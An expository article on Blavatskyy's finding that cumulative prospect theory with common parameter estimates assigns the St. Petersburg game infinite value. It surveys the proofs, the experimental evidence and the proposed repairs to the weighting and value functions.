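# Blavatskyy's result: cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox

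## The St. Petersburg game and how cumulative prospect theory values a gamble

The St. Petersburg game is a coin-tossing gamble that most people would pay only a few dollars to play. In 2005 the economist Pavlo Blavatskyy showed in *Back to the St. Petersburg Paradox?* that cumulative prospect theory (CPT), with the parameters most researchers use, gives the game an infinite value, because the theory inflates small probabilities by more than it discounts large prizes.

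The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed cumulative prospect theory (CPT) in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). It aims to predict how people choose between gambles and makes no claim about how a rational person should choose. For three centuries, theorists have used the St. Petersburg game to test rules that turn a gamble into a single number. Because CPT is descriptive, an infinite value for the game is primarily a problem for it as psychology. It also bears on a separate debate about how people ought to choose, in which some philosophers hope that reweighting probabilities could stop tiny chances of enormous prizes from dominating every decision.

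### The game and the answers to it

A player tosses a fair coin until the first head. If that head comes on toss n, the game pays 2^n dollars, so a head on the first toss pays 2 dollars, a first head on the second toss pays 4, and the prize doubles with every further tail. The chance that the first head comes on toss n is 1/2^n. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability, and here every possible toss contributes the same amount:

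(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum has no limit, so someone who went by expected value alone would pay any finite amount to play once. Yet the player has a 3/4 chance of winning no more than 4 dollars, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out.

Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in a letter of 1713, using a die. The Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer replaced the die with a coin in 1728, according to Neugebauer (2010), in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, and the name comes from the St. Petersburg academy whose journal carried the best-known answer. That answer came from Nicolaus's cousin Daniel. Bernoulli, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, in English 1954), argued that a person should average the usefulness of the prizes, their utility, and that each extra ducat adds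 less utility the more ducats one already has. This assumption leads to a logarithmic utility function. For a player with no other wealth, the utility of 2^n dollars is then ln(2^n) = n ln 2, and the expected utility of the game is

ln 2 × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …) = 2 ln 2 = ln 4.

The series in brackets converges because the probabilities halve at each step while n grows only by one, and its sum is 2. Since ln 4 is also the utility of 4 dollars in hand, this player would be indifferent between the game and a sure 4 dollars, which economists call the gamble's certainty equivalent. Bernoulli's own version paid half as much (1, 2, 4 ducats and so on) and took existing wealth into account. He valued the game at 2 ducats for someone with nothing, about 3 for someone with 10 ducats, 4 for someone with 100 and 6 for someone with 1,000.

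Cramer had reached much the same idea ten years earlier, in two forms. In the first, the utility of money grows as its square root, without an upper limit, but the ducat version still has a finite value of about 2.9 ducats. In the second, money beyond 2^24 ducats (about 16.8 million) adds no utility, and the game is worth 13 ducats.

That difference became important in 1934, when Karl Menger showed that logarithmic utility resolves the paradox only for the original game. If the prizes grow faster, to e^(2^n) dollars, the first four are about $7, $55, $2,981 and $8.9 million. The logarithm of the nth prize is 2^n, so each toss contributes 1/2^n × 2^n = 1 unit of utility, and the sum is again infinite. *Risky Decisions in the Large and in the Small* (Cox and Sadiraj, 2008) gives the general argument. If a utility function rises without limit, then for each n there is a prize with a utility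 of at least 2^n, and a game with these prizes has infinite expected utility. Menger concluded that only bounded utility functions avoid this problem.

Economists accepted this argument for decades. Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, objected that Menger had left out the price of the ticket. Logarithmic utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so a buyer will refuse to pay more than some finite price for the game. Varma, in *St. Petersburg, Menger and slippery infinities*, agreed about the price but replied that Menger's conclusion still holds. A person with logarithmic utility who could have either the game or a trillion dollars for free would still choose the game. The game's certainty equivalent is therefore infinite, even though the most that person would pay for a ticket is finite. Varma's reply seems right, and the certainty equivalent is also the natural measure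 for CPT, which values the game's prizes as pure gains.

Kenneth Arrow suggested a less drastic solution in 1974. Nobody can actually offer a gamble with infinite expected value, so a theory of choice might reasonably exclude such gambles. Rieger and Wang (2006), in *Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox*, state Arrow's result as a proposition: if a gamble's expected value is finite and the utility function is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before, then expected utility is also finite, even if utility has no upper limit. This is because a concave curve never rises above a line tangent to it. If that line is a + bx, expected utility cannot exceed a + b × (expected value). The argument depends on multiplying each utility by its true probability, which CPT does not do.

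### Why economists began to reweight probabilities

Expected utility theory, which grew out of Bernoulli's proposal, replaces amounts of money with their utilities but leaves the probabilities unchanged. By the 1980s, a good deal of evidence showed that people do not choose this way, whatever the shape of their utility function. The most famous example is a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Tversky and Kahneman tested a version of it on 156 money managers, with outcomes that depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index.

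In the first problem, one option paid $25,000 whatever happened. The other paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more. The sure $25,000 was chosen by 68 percent of the managers. The second problem was the same except that both options paid nothing if the index rose by less than 30 points. This time 77 percent preferred the chance of $75,000, and 53 percent of the managers switched from the safer option to the riskier one. No utility function can produce that switch under expected utility theory, because the change removes the same amount, with the same probability, from both options. A theory can accommodate it if the same loss of probability matters more when it makes a certain gain uncertain than when it makes an uncertain gain less likely.

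The appeal of lottery tickets suggests that people distort small probabilities in a similar way. Tversky and Kahneman asked 25 graduate students to choose repeatedly between gambles and sure sums, and worked out certainty equivalents from the choices. The median for a 5 percent chance of $100 was $14, nearly three times its expected value of $5. Expected utility theory with a concave utility function would put it below $5. Students made the risk-seeking choice 78 percent of the time for gains with a probability of 10 percent or less, but only 10 percent of the time for gains with a probability of at least one half.

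These students received a flat fee, so they may have answered carelessly. In response to this concern, Tversky and Kahneman cited an experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata at Beijing University, where participants in the best-paid condition earned about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Their average certainty equivalent for a 5 percent bet was still three times its expected value, so high stakes did not remove the taste for long shots. However, the study tested no probability below 5 percent, and the St. Petersburg game involves far lower ones.

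### The value function and the weighting function

CPT changes both ingredients of expected utility. It measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually the person's present position, instead of as levels of total wealth. The St. Petersburg game never takes money away, so only the half of the theory that deals with gains matters here. For gains the value function is usually a power function,

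v(x) = x^α,

and Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate of α was 0.88. This curve is only mildly concave: doubling a prize multiplies its value by 1.84. It is still enough to tame the original game if the probabilities stay as they are. Averaging 2^(0.88n) with the true chances gives a finite sum, and the certainty equivalent comes to about 16 dollars. Any infinity must therefore come from the second ingredient.

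That ingredient is the weighting function w, which turns the probability of getting at least a given prize into a weight. The 1992 form is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ),

with a median estimate of γ = 0.61 for gains. It runs from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. In between it is steep near both ends and flatter in the middle, so it lifts small probabilities and lowers moderate and large ones.

The decision weight of a prize, the number that multiplies its value, comes from working down from the top. The best prize gets w(chance of that prize). Every other prize gets

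w(chance of at least this prize) − w(chance of a better prize).

The value of the gamble is the sum of each v(x) times its decision weight. The weights always sum to w(1) = 1 because the differences cancel when added. John Quiggin proposed weights of this kind in 1982, and theories that use them are called rank-dependent.

The original prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky (1979) published in *Prospect Theory* thirteen years before CPT, weighted each probability separately, so it could value a gamble above its best prize. Suppose a gamble has twenty slightly different prizes, all just under $100, each with a chance of 1/20. The 1992 function gives each chance a weight of about 0.13 when applied to it separately, and the twenty weights add up to 2.6. The gamble is then valued at nearly $300, although no prize reaches $100. The original theory avoided such results by assuming that people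 discard obviously inferior options before they evaluate the rest. The problem cannot arise in CPT, because it builds the weights from the top down.

To illustrate the whole procedure, suppose a gamble pays $100 with a probability of 10 percent and $50 otherwise. Its expected value is $55.

- The top prize has decision weight w(0.1) = 0.186.
- The player is certain of at least $50, so the lower prize has decision weight w(1) − w(0.1) = 0.814.
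- The values of the prizes are 100^0.88 = 57.54 and 50^0.88 = 31.27.
- The value of the gamble is 0.186 × 57.54 + 0.814 × 31.27, or about 36.16.

The sure sum with a value of 36.16 is 36.16^(1/0.88), or about $58.99. This is about $4 more than the gamble's expected value, because the weight on the $100 prize is nearly double its probability. If the chance of $100 rises to one half, the same steps give $70.50, which is less than the expected value of $75. The students' median certainty equivalents for these two gambles were $59 and $71. These are close to the calculated sums, but the parameters come from the same students' choices, so the agreement illustrates the fit but does not test it.

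In the two-prize gamble the distortion is modest. It grows as the probability shrinks, and the St. Petersburg game supplies probabilities as small as one likes:

| Winning at least | True chance p | w(p) at γ = 0.61 | w(p) ÷ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 1/2 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| $64 | 1/32 | 0.10 | 3.3 |
| $2,048 | 1/1,024 | 0.014 | 15 |
| $2,097,152 | 1/1,048,576 (2^−20) | 0.00021 | 220 |

When p is very small, each halving of p raises the ratio in the last column by about 30 percent, and the ratio has no upper limit. This raises the gamble's value, while the concavity of v lowers it. Blavatskyy's condition for a finite value is that α be smaller than γ.

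The lower rows of the table go well beyond anything measured by 1992. Tversky and Kahneman recommended their formula as a good approximation for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. They also warned that the weighting function is "not well-behaved near the endpoints", where people may greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it entirely. In the St. Petersburg game, the chance of winning at least $64 is already 1/32, or about 0.03, so the weights for all but the first few prizes come from the part of the curve where the formula is least reliable.

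## Blavatskyy's proof that the value is infinite

Blavatskyy's proof is about two pages long and requires no mathematics more advanced than a geometric series. It compares how quickly the value of the prizes grows from one toss to the next with how quickly their decision weights shrink.

### The sum and its condition

To win at least 2^n dollars, a player needs tails on the first n − 1 tosses, which has a probability of 2^(1−n). Winning more than that takes one further tail, so the chance of a better prize is 2^(−n). The decision weight of the nth prize is the difference between the weights of these two chances, and the value of the game is

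v(2) × [w(1) − w(1/2)] + v(4) × [w(1/2) − w(1/4)] + v(8) × [w(1/4) − w(1/8)] + …

or, written generally, the sum over n = 1, 2, 3, … of

v(2^n) × [w(2^(1−n)) − w(2^(−n))].

Any finite number of terms has a finite sum, so everything depends on the later ones, where the probabilities are tiny. There the 1992 weighting function becomes much simpler. Its denominator, (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ), approaches 1 as p approaches zero, which leaves w(p) ≈ p^γ. With γ = 0.61 the approximation is already within about 2 percent at p = 1/1,024, and it keeps improving as p falls. If v(x) = x^α, the nth term is then close to

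2^(αn) × [2^(γ(1−n)) − 2^(−γn)] = (2^γ − 1) × 2^((α−γ)n).

Each term is 2^(α−γ) times the one before. The sum is finite only if this factor is below 1, meaning α is smaller than γ. If α equals γ, the terms approach 2^γ − 1, so the sum is still infinite. With α = 0.88 and γ = 0.61, the factor is 2^0.27, or about 1.21, so the terms eventually grow by about a fifth with each toss.

The factor is about 1.21 because one more tail doubles the prize, which multiplies its value by 1.84, and halves the probability, which multiplies the decision weight by about 0.66. With true probabilities the factor would be only 1.84 × 0.5 = 0.92. Without the approximation, the first five terms are 1.07, 0.44, 0.52, 0.69 and 0.94. The tenth is about 3.2 and the twentieth about 22. The certainty equivalent is therefore infinite, so a person with these parameters would prefer the game to any sure sum.

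The same total can also be arranged by the steps between prizes. Every player is certain of 2 dollars, has a 1/2 chance of moving up to at least 4, a 1/4 chance of moving up to at least 8, and so on. This gives

v(2) + the sum over k = 1, 2, 3, … of [v(2^(k+1)) − v(2^k)] × w(2^(−k)).

The bracket is the value added by moving up one prize, and w(2^(−k)) is the weight on the chance of getting that far. The two forms agree as long as w(p) approaches zero as p does. In the second form, the later terms are close to (2^α − 1) × 2^((α−γ)k), so the condition is the same. But each term now contains a single weight instead of a difference between two, which makes it easier to see that, for the total to be finite, a different weighting function's weights must shrink fast enough to outpace the growing steps in value.

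### What experiments imply about the parameters

Blavatskyy compared the condition with estimates from eight well-known studies. Some of them used a weighting function that Goldstein and Einhorn introduced in 1987,

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1−p)^γ),

where the extra parameter δ raises or lowers the whole curve. For small p this is close to δp^γ. The constant δ multiplies all the later terms equally, so it cannot make an infinite sum finite, and α must again be smaller than γ.

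| Study | α | γ, 1992 function | γ, Goldstein–Einhorn function | Is α below γ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman (1992) | 0.88 | 0.61 | – | No |
| Camerer and Ho (1994) | 0.37 | 0.56 | – | Yes |
| Tversky and Fox (1995) | 0.88 | – | 0.69 | No |
| Wu and Gonzalez (1996) | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.68 | Yes |
| Abdellaoui (2000) | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.60 | No |
| Bleichrodt and Pinto (2000) | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.55 | No |
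| Kilka and Weber (2001) | 0.76–1.00 | – | 0.30–0.51 | No |
| Abdellaoui and colleagues (2003) | 0.91 | – | 0.76 | No |

Only two of the eight studies give the game a finite value. In the 1992 function, Camerer and Ho's parameters produce a certainty equivalent of about $19 and Wu and Gonzalez's about $16, so CPT can give sensible answers with empirically estimated parameters. However, Camerer and Ho weighted each probability separately instead of using CPT's cumulative weights, so *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) left their study out of a much larger collection of estimates.

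That collection covers 812 estimates from 166 papers, based on the choices of about 52,000 people in 69 countries. The mean for gains corresponds to α = 0.67 (95 percent interval 0.64 to 0.69), and the mean γ is 0.68 (0.66 to 0.70), which puts the average almost exactly on Blavatskyy's borderline. Compared with the 1992 estimates, the value function is considerably more concave and the weighting function somewhat less distorted.

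Taken at face value, these means satisfy the condition by 0.01. But the 1992 function would still give the game a certainty equivalent of about $770, which would become infinite if α rose by 0.01. The comparison is also rough, because the mean γ combines estimates for gains and losses and from several weighting functions. About 40 percent of the estimates come from a family that includes Drazen Prelec's 1998 function, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ). When γ is below 1, this function approaches zero more slowly than any positive power of p, so the game has infinite value for every positive α.

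Estimates also vary widely between studies, which the averages don't show. According to *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026), 14 percent of the meta-analysis's estimates for gains have α of 1 or more, so the value function does not flatten. For these estimates, any γ below 1 gives the game infinite value.

Some of the variation seems to come from how researchers ask their questions. Imai and colleagues found that choice lists, in which participants compare a gamble with a series of alternatives, are associated with less concave value functions and lower γ than single choices between two gambles. Both differences make an infinite value more likely. The studies compared may differ in other ways, so the association does not establish that the lists are responsible. Still, it is a reason to doubt that α and γ are fixed traits. The literature as a whole supports a weaker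 claim than the eight studies did. CPT often gives the game infinite value with realistic parameters, but the average parameters do not establish whether the value is infinite.

### Infinite value from a finite expected value

Arrow's exclusion of gambles with infinite expected value is enough to prevent infinite utilities in expected utility theory with a concave utility function. Rieger and Wang found, independently of Blavatskyy, that the remaining gambles can still have infinite value under CPT.

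Consider a version of the game that pays 1.8^n dollars instead of 2^n. The first four prizes are $1.80, $3.24, $5.83 and $10.50, and seven players in eight win less than $6. The expected value is

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9 dollars.

Under CPT with the 1992 parameters, each further toss multiplies the value of the prize by 1.8^0.88, or about 1.68, while the decision weight again falls to about 0.66 of what it was. Each later term is therefore about 1.10 times the one before it, so the sum is infinite. The CPT value is still infinite when the prizes grow more slowly, as 1.62^n dollars, although their expected value is then only about $4.26.

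Rieger and Wang's own example is a continuous gamble in which the probability density of a prize x above $1 is proportional to x^(−q), so large prizes are rarer when q is larger. Expected value is finite whenever q is greater than 2, but CPT value is infinite unless q is greater than 1 + α/γ, which is about 2.44 with the 1992 parameters. Every q between 2 and 2.44 therefore gives a gamble with a finite expected value and an infinite CPT value.

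They also proved that a gamble with a finite expected value has a finite CPT value if the value function grows like x^α for large prizes, the weighting function behaves like p^γ near zero, and α < γ. A finite expected value limits how large the rare prizes can be. If a player has a chance p of winning at least x, that chance alone contributes at least p × x to the expected value E, so x cannot exceed E/p. The value of such a prize is at most about (E/p)^α, and its weight is about p^γ. Their product is proportional to p^(γ−α), which shrinks by a constant factor each time p halves if α < γ, so the contributions have a finite sum.

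In the original St. Petersburg game, prizes grow at the fastest rate this limit allows, doubling whenever the probability halves, so the condition that makes its CPT value finite does the same for every gamble with a finite expected value. Rieger and Wang showed that CPT value is finite, whatever the parameters, for gambles whose large prizes become rare exponentially fast, as in a normal distribution. It is also finite for any gamble with a largest prize.

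### Games with a largest prize

One could dismiss the infinite value as a mathematical curiosity because every real gamble has a largest prize. *On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries* (Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt, 2008) describes how this reply defends expected value theory. If the organiser can pay at most 2^25 dollars, about $33.6 million, the game has an expected value of only $26, so refusing to pay a fortune for it is consistent with the theory.

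The reply works much less well for CPT. With the same cap and the 1992 parameters, the certainty equivalent is about $990. In the rearranged sum, a cap of 2^N dollars simply removes every term after k = N − 1, which makes the values easy to calculate:

| Largest prize | Expected value | CPT certainty equivalent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^10 dollars (about $1,000) | $11 | $31 | 2.9 |
| 2^20 dollars (about $1 million) | $21 | $334 | 16 |
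| 2^30 dollars (about $1.1 billion) | $31 | $2,900 | 94 |
| 2^40 dollars (about $1.1 trillion) | $41 | $24,500 | 600 |

The third figure matches the $2,899.88 in Sejdiu's doctoral thesis, *Paradoxes, Prices, and Preferences* (2019). Sejdiu wrote the thesis's chapter on CPT with Maik Dierkes. Doubling the cap adds one dollar to the expected value but raises the certainty equivalent by about 24 percent once the cap is large. A person who paid $2,900 for the game with a billion-dollar cap would profit about once in 2,048 plays.

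Most of this excess comes from probabilities outside the range for which Tversky and Kahneman recommended their formula. If the largest prize is $32, every probability in the game is at least 1/16, which is within that range. The expected value is then $6 and the certainty equivalent is $7.41, about a quarter higher. The much larger figures in the table are a serious problem for anyone who extends the formula to tiny probabilities, but they are weaker evidence against the formula as a description of the choices Tversky and Kahneman used to estimate it.

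Cox and Sadiraj suggest checking this kind of extension with capped games. Parameters that describe choices over a range of prizes should also predict choices in a capped game with prizes in that range. Experimenters can afford to run such a game, so they can test the prediction even if they can't test the infinite version.

Parameters that satisfy Blavatskyy's condition can also fail the check. Sejdiu considers α = 0.50 and γ = 0.61, which give the uncapped game a finite certainty equivalent of about $38. But for every cap from 2^7 to 2^29 dollars, the certainty equivalent is higher than the expected value. With these parameters, the theory predicts that people will pay more than the expected value to play those capped games, so a finite value for the uncapped game is only a minimum requirement for a theory of how people respond to it.

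### What people pay for capped games

Sejdiu cites an experiment by Hayden and Platt (2009) in which people bid on capped games with real money at stake. Their bids were typically below $4, twice the smallest prize, and changing the cap hardly affected them. By contrast, CPT with the 1992 parameters predicts $31 for a cap of about $1,000, and more than ten times as much for a cap of about $1 million.

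Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt tested choices instead of bids. In February 2007, thirty people at the University of Magdeburg decided whether to pay their own money to play each of nine games. Game N allowed at most N tosses and paid 2^n euros if the first head came on toss n. A run of N tails paid nothing, which makes these games slightly worse than the capped games in the table. Game N had an expected value of N euros and cost 25 cents less. The longest game cost €8.75 and had a top prize of €512. At the end, the experimenters drew one of each participant's nine decisions at random and carried it out.

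Participants refused 127 of the 270 offers, or 47 percent, and 26 of the 30 refused at least one. Acceptance fell steadily as the games got longer: 87 percent took the one-toss game, 53 percent the five-toss game and 17 percent the nine-toss game. Cox and colleagues designed the study to test expected value theory, which predicts that everyone accepts every offer. Part of the decline may be because a 25-cent discount is a quarter of the expected value of the shortest game but less than 3 percent of that of the longest, so it compensates for less of the risk in longer games.

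CPT, however, predicts more enthusiasm for the longest game, where participants showed the least. With the 1992 parameters, the prizes in this nine-toss game have a certainty equivalent of about €21, more than twice the €8.75 price. CPT still predicts that a typical person buys the game if the price is subtracted from every prize, so that winning €2 counts as a loss. In Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, and the weighting function for losses has γ = 0.69. The possible gains then contribute about 11.5 and the possible losses about −7.3, which leaves a clearly positive total. Yet 83 percent of participants refused to buy the game. The sample is small, but the error is large and does not depend on infinite prizes or on probabilities below 1/512.

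One possible explanation is that people treat the smallest chances as zero and so ignore the largest prizes. *The St. Petersburg Paradox Despite Risk-seeking Preferences* (Cox, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) tested this by turning the prizes into losses. Fifteen students could accept N euros to play a game of up to N tosses, in which they lost 2^n euros if the first head came on toss n. The payment equalled the expected loss. Someone who ignored small chances would find longer games more attractive, because each additional toss raised the payment by a euro and added only an unlikely large loss. Instead, the students refused more often as the number of tosses rose, almost as regularly as they had for gains.

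Fifteen volunteers who were willing to risk losing money are hardly representative, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 86 students, using waiting time instead of money. A control group of 36 chose between simple gambles on how long they would have to wait, and their choices were risk-seeking. In the other two groups, students again refused the St. Petersburg games more often as the number of tosses increased.

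For losses, this pattern is compatible with CPT, since under CPT people also overweight a small chance of a very large loss. For gains, the same overweighting should make the longer games more attractive, but the Magdeburg participants increasingly turned them down.

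## The proposed repairs and what each one costs

Rieger and Wang list four ways to keep CPT from producing infinite values: requiring α to be smaller than γ, capping the value function, changing the weighting function near zero, and restricting the theory to gambles whose large prizes are rare enough.

The last option, which changes the least, is to decline to apply CPT to a gamble unless it has a largest prize or its large prizes become exponentially rare. Rieger and Wang find this "somehow dissatisfying", partly because someone searching for the best gamble under given constraints may end up with one of infinite value. The restriction also does not change the $2,900 price of the game with a billion-dollar cap.

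### Requiring α to be smaller than γ

One repair is to accept only parameters that satisfy Blavatskyy's condition. Most of the studies he compared would then have to be wrong. Kaivanto (2008), in *Alternation bias and the parameterization of cumulative prospect theory*, objects that this would be "a fundamental reparameterization" of the theory.

The alternation bias in Kaivanto's title suggests a way to keep the usual parameters. People tend to expect heads and tails to alternate more than they really do, so they may underestimate the chance of a long run of tails. Suppose someone puts the chance of another tail at q instead of one half. Each later term in the sum is then about 2^α × q^γ times the one before it, and with the 1992 parameters the total is finite only if q is below about 0.37. That would be a strong bias, and it would not affect gambles that state their probabilities outright,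 some of which also have infinite CPT value.

Even when α is smaller than γ, the game's value can be infinite if the prizes grow faster. If the game pays m^n dollars, the value is finite only when m^α is less than 2^γ. Camerer and Ho's estimates, α = 0.37 and γ = 0.56, satisfy this for m up to about 2.85. If the game pays 3^n dollars, each later term is about 2 percent larger than the one before, and the sum is infinite. With true probabilities, the same value function would give a finite sum even if prizes grew 6.5-fold at each toss. The condition α < γ is enough for every gamble with a finite expected value, but the 3^n game has an infinite one. Relying on that condition therefore requires a second repair, which is to exclude gambles with infinite expected value.

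With Prelec's function and γ below 1, no positive α is small enough to make the price finite, but researchers have good reasons to keep this function. In *Probability Weighting Functions*, al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2010) describe three sets of axioms that lead to it and cite a comparison by Stott in which it predicted choices best when combined with a power value function. A more concave value function makes the price finite. With v(x) = ln(1 + x) and γ = 0.53, the game is worth about $11, although this combination has trouble with the common ratio effect, discussed below.

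### Putting a ceiling on the value function

A ceiling always works. Decision weights sum to 1, so the value of a gamble is a weighted average of the values of its prizes and cannot exceed the ceiling. In 2006 De Giorgi and Hens proposed a function of this kind, proportional to

v(x) = 1 − e^(−λx),

with λ of about 0.2. If x is in dollars, v reaches 98 percent of its ceiling at $20. Combined with the 1992 weighting function, it prices the full game at $3.82, and capping the game at $32 lowers the price by less than a cent. This fits the bids that Hayden and Platt observed.

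The drawback appears in other gambles. Cox and Sadiraj prove one proposition for value functions without an upper bound and another for those with one.

- If v has no ceiling and every prize has a positive decision weight, some version of the St. Petersburg game has infinite value. To construct it, one makes each prize so large that its value times its decision weight is at least 1. This extends Menger's argument to rank-dependent theories.
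- If v has a ceiling, then for any sum x there is a finite amount L such that the person prefers x + L for sure to an even chance of x or any larger sum whatever. Even a prize worth the full ceiling would raise the gamble's value only to (1 − w(½)) × v(x) + w(½) × ceiling. This is less than the ceiling, so some finite sure sum is worth more.

For example, an expected utility maximiser with λ = 0.29 would rather have $25 for sure than an even chance of $22 or any other sum, however large. Someone with De Giorgi and Hens's λ = 0.2 and the 1992 weighting function would take $3 over an even chance of winning a trillion dollars.

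The second proposition does not limit how large L may be, so the caution it implies need not be absurd if L is large. Suppose that v follows x^0.88 up to 2^30 dollars, about $1.1 billion, and stays flat after that. An even chance of nothing or an unlimited sum is then worth about $400 million, and many people might prefer $400 million for sure. But the full game now has the same value as the game capped at 2^30 dollars, so its price is $2,900. Lowering the ceiling to $1,024 reduces the price to $31, but it also makes the person indifferent between winning $1,024 and winning $1 billion. With this shape of value function, a ceiling low enough to give a sensible price is too low to give sensible results for other decisions.

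### Changing the weights of the smallest chances

The 1992 weighting function and Prelec's are both infinitely steep at zero, so w(p)/p has no upper limit. If w(p) instead never exceeds some fixed multiple of p, each step in the rearranged sum contributes at most that multiple of its contribution under the true probabilities. CPT value is then finite whenever expected utility is finite, and Arrow's exclusion of gambles with infinite expected value again prevents the paradox.

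Rieger and Wang propose the simplest polynomial with a finite slope at zero and the usual shape. In a slightly rearranged form, it is

w(p) = p + [3(1 − d) / (c² − c + 1)] × p(1 − p)(c − p),

where c and d lie between 0 and 1. The function overweights probabilities below c and underweights those above it, and the distortion is stronger when d is smaller. With c = 0.4, d = 0.5 and α = 0.88, Sejdiu calculates a price of $26.18 for the full game. The price of a capped game still exceeds its expected value for every cap from $8 to $262,144.

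The main objection to this function is that it distorts small probabilities too little to explain why people buy lottery tickets and insurance. With the parameters above, the weight on a small chance is at most 1.79 times its probability. A 5 percent chance of $100 is worth $5.90, whereas the 1992 function gives about $10 and the median for Tversky and Kahneman's students was $14. A one-in-a-million chance of $1 million is worth only 29 cents, although its expected value is $1. For that ticket to be worth $1, the weight would have to be more than five times the probability, but the cubic function always keeps it below four times, whatever the values of c and d.

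Insurance creates the same difficulty. In CPT, the value function for losses makes people prefer a risk to a sure loss, so they will pay a fair premium only if they overweight the small chance of disaster strongly enough.

A function with a steeper but still finite slope could accommodate both kinds of behaviour over a chosen range of probabilities, but a steeper slope also makes the St. Petersburg game worth more. For instance, the function could follow the 1992 curve down to a probability of 2^−20, about one in a million, and then continue in a straight line to zero. Its slope at zero would be finite, but the full game would be worth about $1,500.

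al-Nowaihi and Dhami go in the other direction and make people nearly ignore the smallest chances. Their composite function joins three pieces of Prelec curves, in a version with an extra parameter. The middle piece has the usual shape. The lowest uses an exponent above 1, which makes w(p) shrink faster than p as p approaches zero. Each further halving of the probability then cuts the weight by a larger factor than the last, so the weights eventually outpace any power value function, even if the game pays 3^n or 10^n dollars. They do not outpace every sequence of prizes, because the first of Cox and Sadiraj's propositions still applies.

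In support of this shape, al-Nowaihi and Dhami cite a 1978 study of insurance by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues, who varied the probability of a loss while keeping the expected loss constant. Far fewer people bought insurance once the probability fell below a certain point. By contrast, the students who faced St. Petersburg games with losses did not ignore unlikely large losses. Both findings may hold for some people, and al-Nowaihi and Dhami mention evidence that some people attend mainly to the probability of a loss and others to its size. But the price of the full game depends on where the lowest piece of the curve begins, and a function fitted to choices between ordinary gambles gives little information about that. Tail discounting, which gives the best outcomes no weight once their combined probability is low enough, also requires a threshold.

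### The conflict with the common ratio effect

A repair that reduces the weight given to the smallest chances may also leave the weighting function unable to explain the common ratio effect, which it was meant to explain. In an experiment that Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1979, 80 percent of 95 participants preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80 percent chance of 4,000. When both chances were cut to a quarter, 65 percent preferred a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000. This reversal violates expected utility theory, in which cutting both probabilities in the same proportion cannot change which option a person prefers.

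Sejdiu and Dierkes use pairs with equal expected values, such as a chance p of $3,000 or half that chance of $6,000. People typically choose the $3,000 gamble when p is 0.9 and the $6,000 gamble when p is 0.002. CPT predicts the riskier choice when

w(p/2) / w(p) > v(3,000) / v(6,000).

For a power value function, the right-hand side is 2^(−α), or 0.54 with the 1992 estimate. With the 1992 weighting function, the left-hand side is larger than this for every p below about 0.91, so the theory predicts the switch. With Camerer and Ho's parameters or Wu and Gonzalez's, it instead predicts that people choose the safer gamble at every p. These were also the only two sets of estimates in Blavatskyy's comparison that gave the St. Petersburg game a finite price.

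That is no coincidence. Suppose that v is a power function, that w is continuous, and that below some probability a person always welcomes a gamble with twice the prize and half the chance. In symbols, v(2x) × w(p/2) is at least v(x) × w(p) for every small enough p. Setting x = 2^k and p = 2^(−k) gives

v(2^(k+1)) × w(2^(−(k+1))) ≥ v(2^k) × w(2^(−k)).

So the product v(2^k) × w(2^(−k)) never falls from some toss onwards. Each term of the sum arranged by steps is (2^α − 1) times this product, so the terms stay above a fixed positive amount and their sum is infinite. The game therefore has no finite price for someone who prefers the riskier gamble at all small probabilities.

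Sejdiu and Dierkes extend the conflict to all continuous, strictly increasing value and weighting functions, provided that the common ratio effect persists however large the prizes become. In their general proof, they wrongly claim that the price is infinite whenever w(p/2)/w(p) and v(x/2)/v(x) approach the same limit between 0 and 1. The function w(p) = p^γ / (1 + ln(1/p))², with α = γ, is a counterexample because the terms v(2^k) × w(2^(−k)) equal 1/(1 + k ln 2)² and have a finite sum. However, someone with these value and weighting functions never prefers the riskier gamble, so the counterexample does not contradict the argument for power functions.

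Value functions that flatten more quickly can give the game a finite price and still produce the common ratio effect for small prizes, but not for prizes like those in the experiments. With De Giorgi and Hens's function and Prelec's weights at γ = 0.53, a person prefers the riskier gamble at p = 0.002 only if its prize is below about $18. The logarithmic function that priced the game at $11 also fails for large prizes, since it predicts the riskier choice for a prize of $6,000 only when p is below about one in 14 billion.

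### A weighting function that jumps at zero

Sejdiu and Dierkes conclude that the weighting function must be discontinuous. They recommend

w(p) = a + bp for 0 < p < 1, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1,

so that any chance at all, however small, has a weight of at least a. There is some evidence for a shape like this. Barseghyan and colleagues fitted a curve to the insurance deductibles chosen by more than 4,000 households, and in 2013 they reported a weight of 0.061 as the probability approached zero.

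With a = 0.1, b = 0.8 and α = 0.7, the function predicts a switch between the common ratio gambles at p = 0.42 and, according to Sejdiu, a price of $5.89 for the St. Petersburg game. That calculation uses 0.9 for w(1). With w(1) = 1, as the definition requires, the price is $6.29, which is still reasonable.

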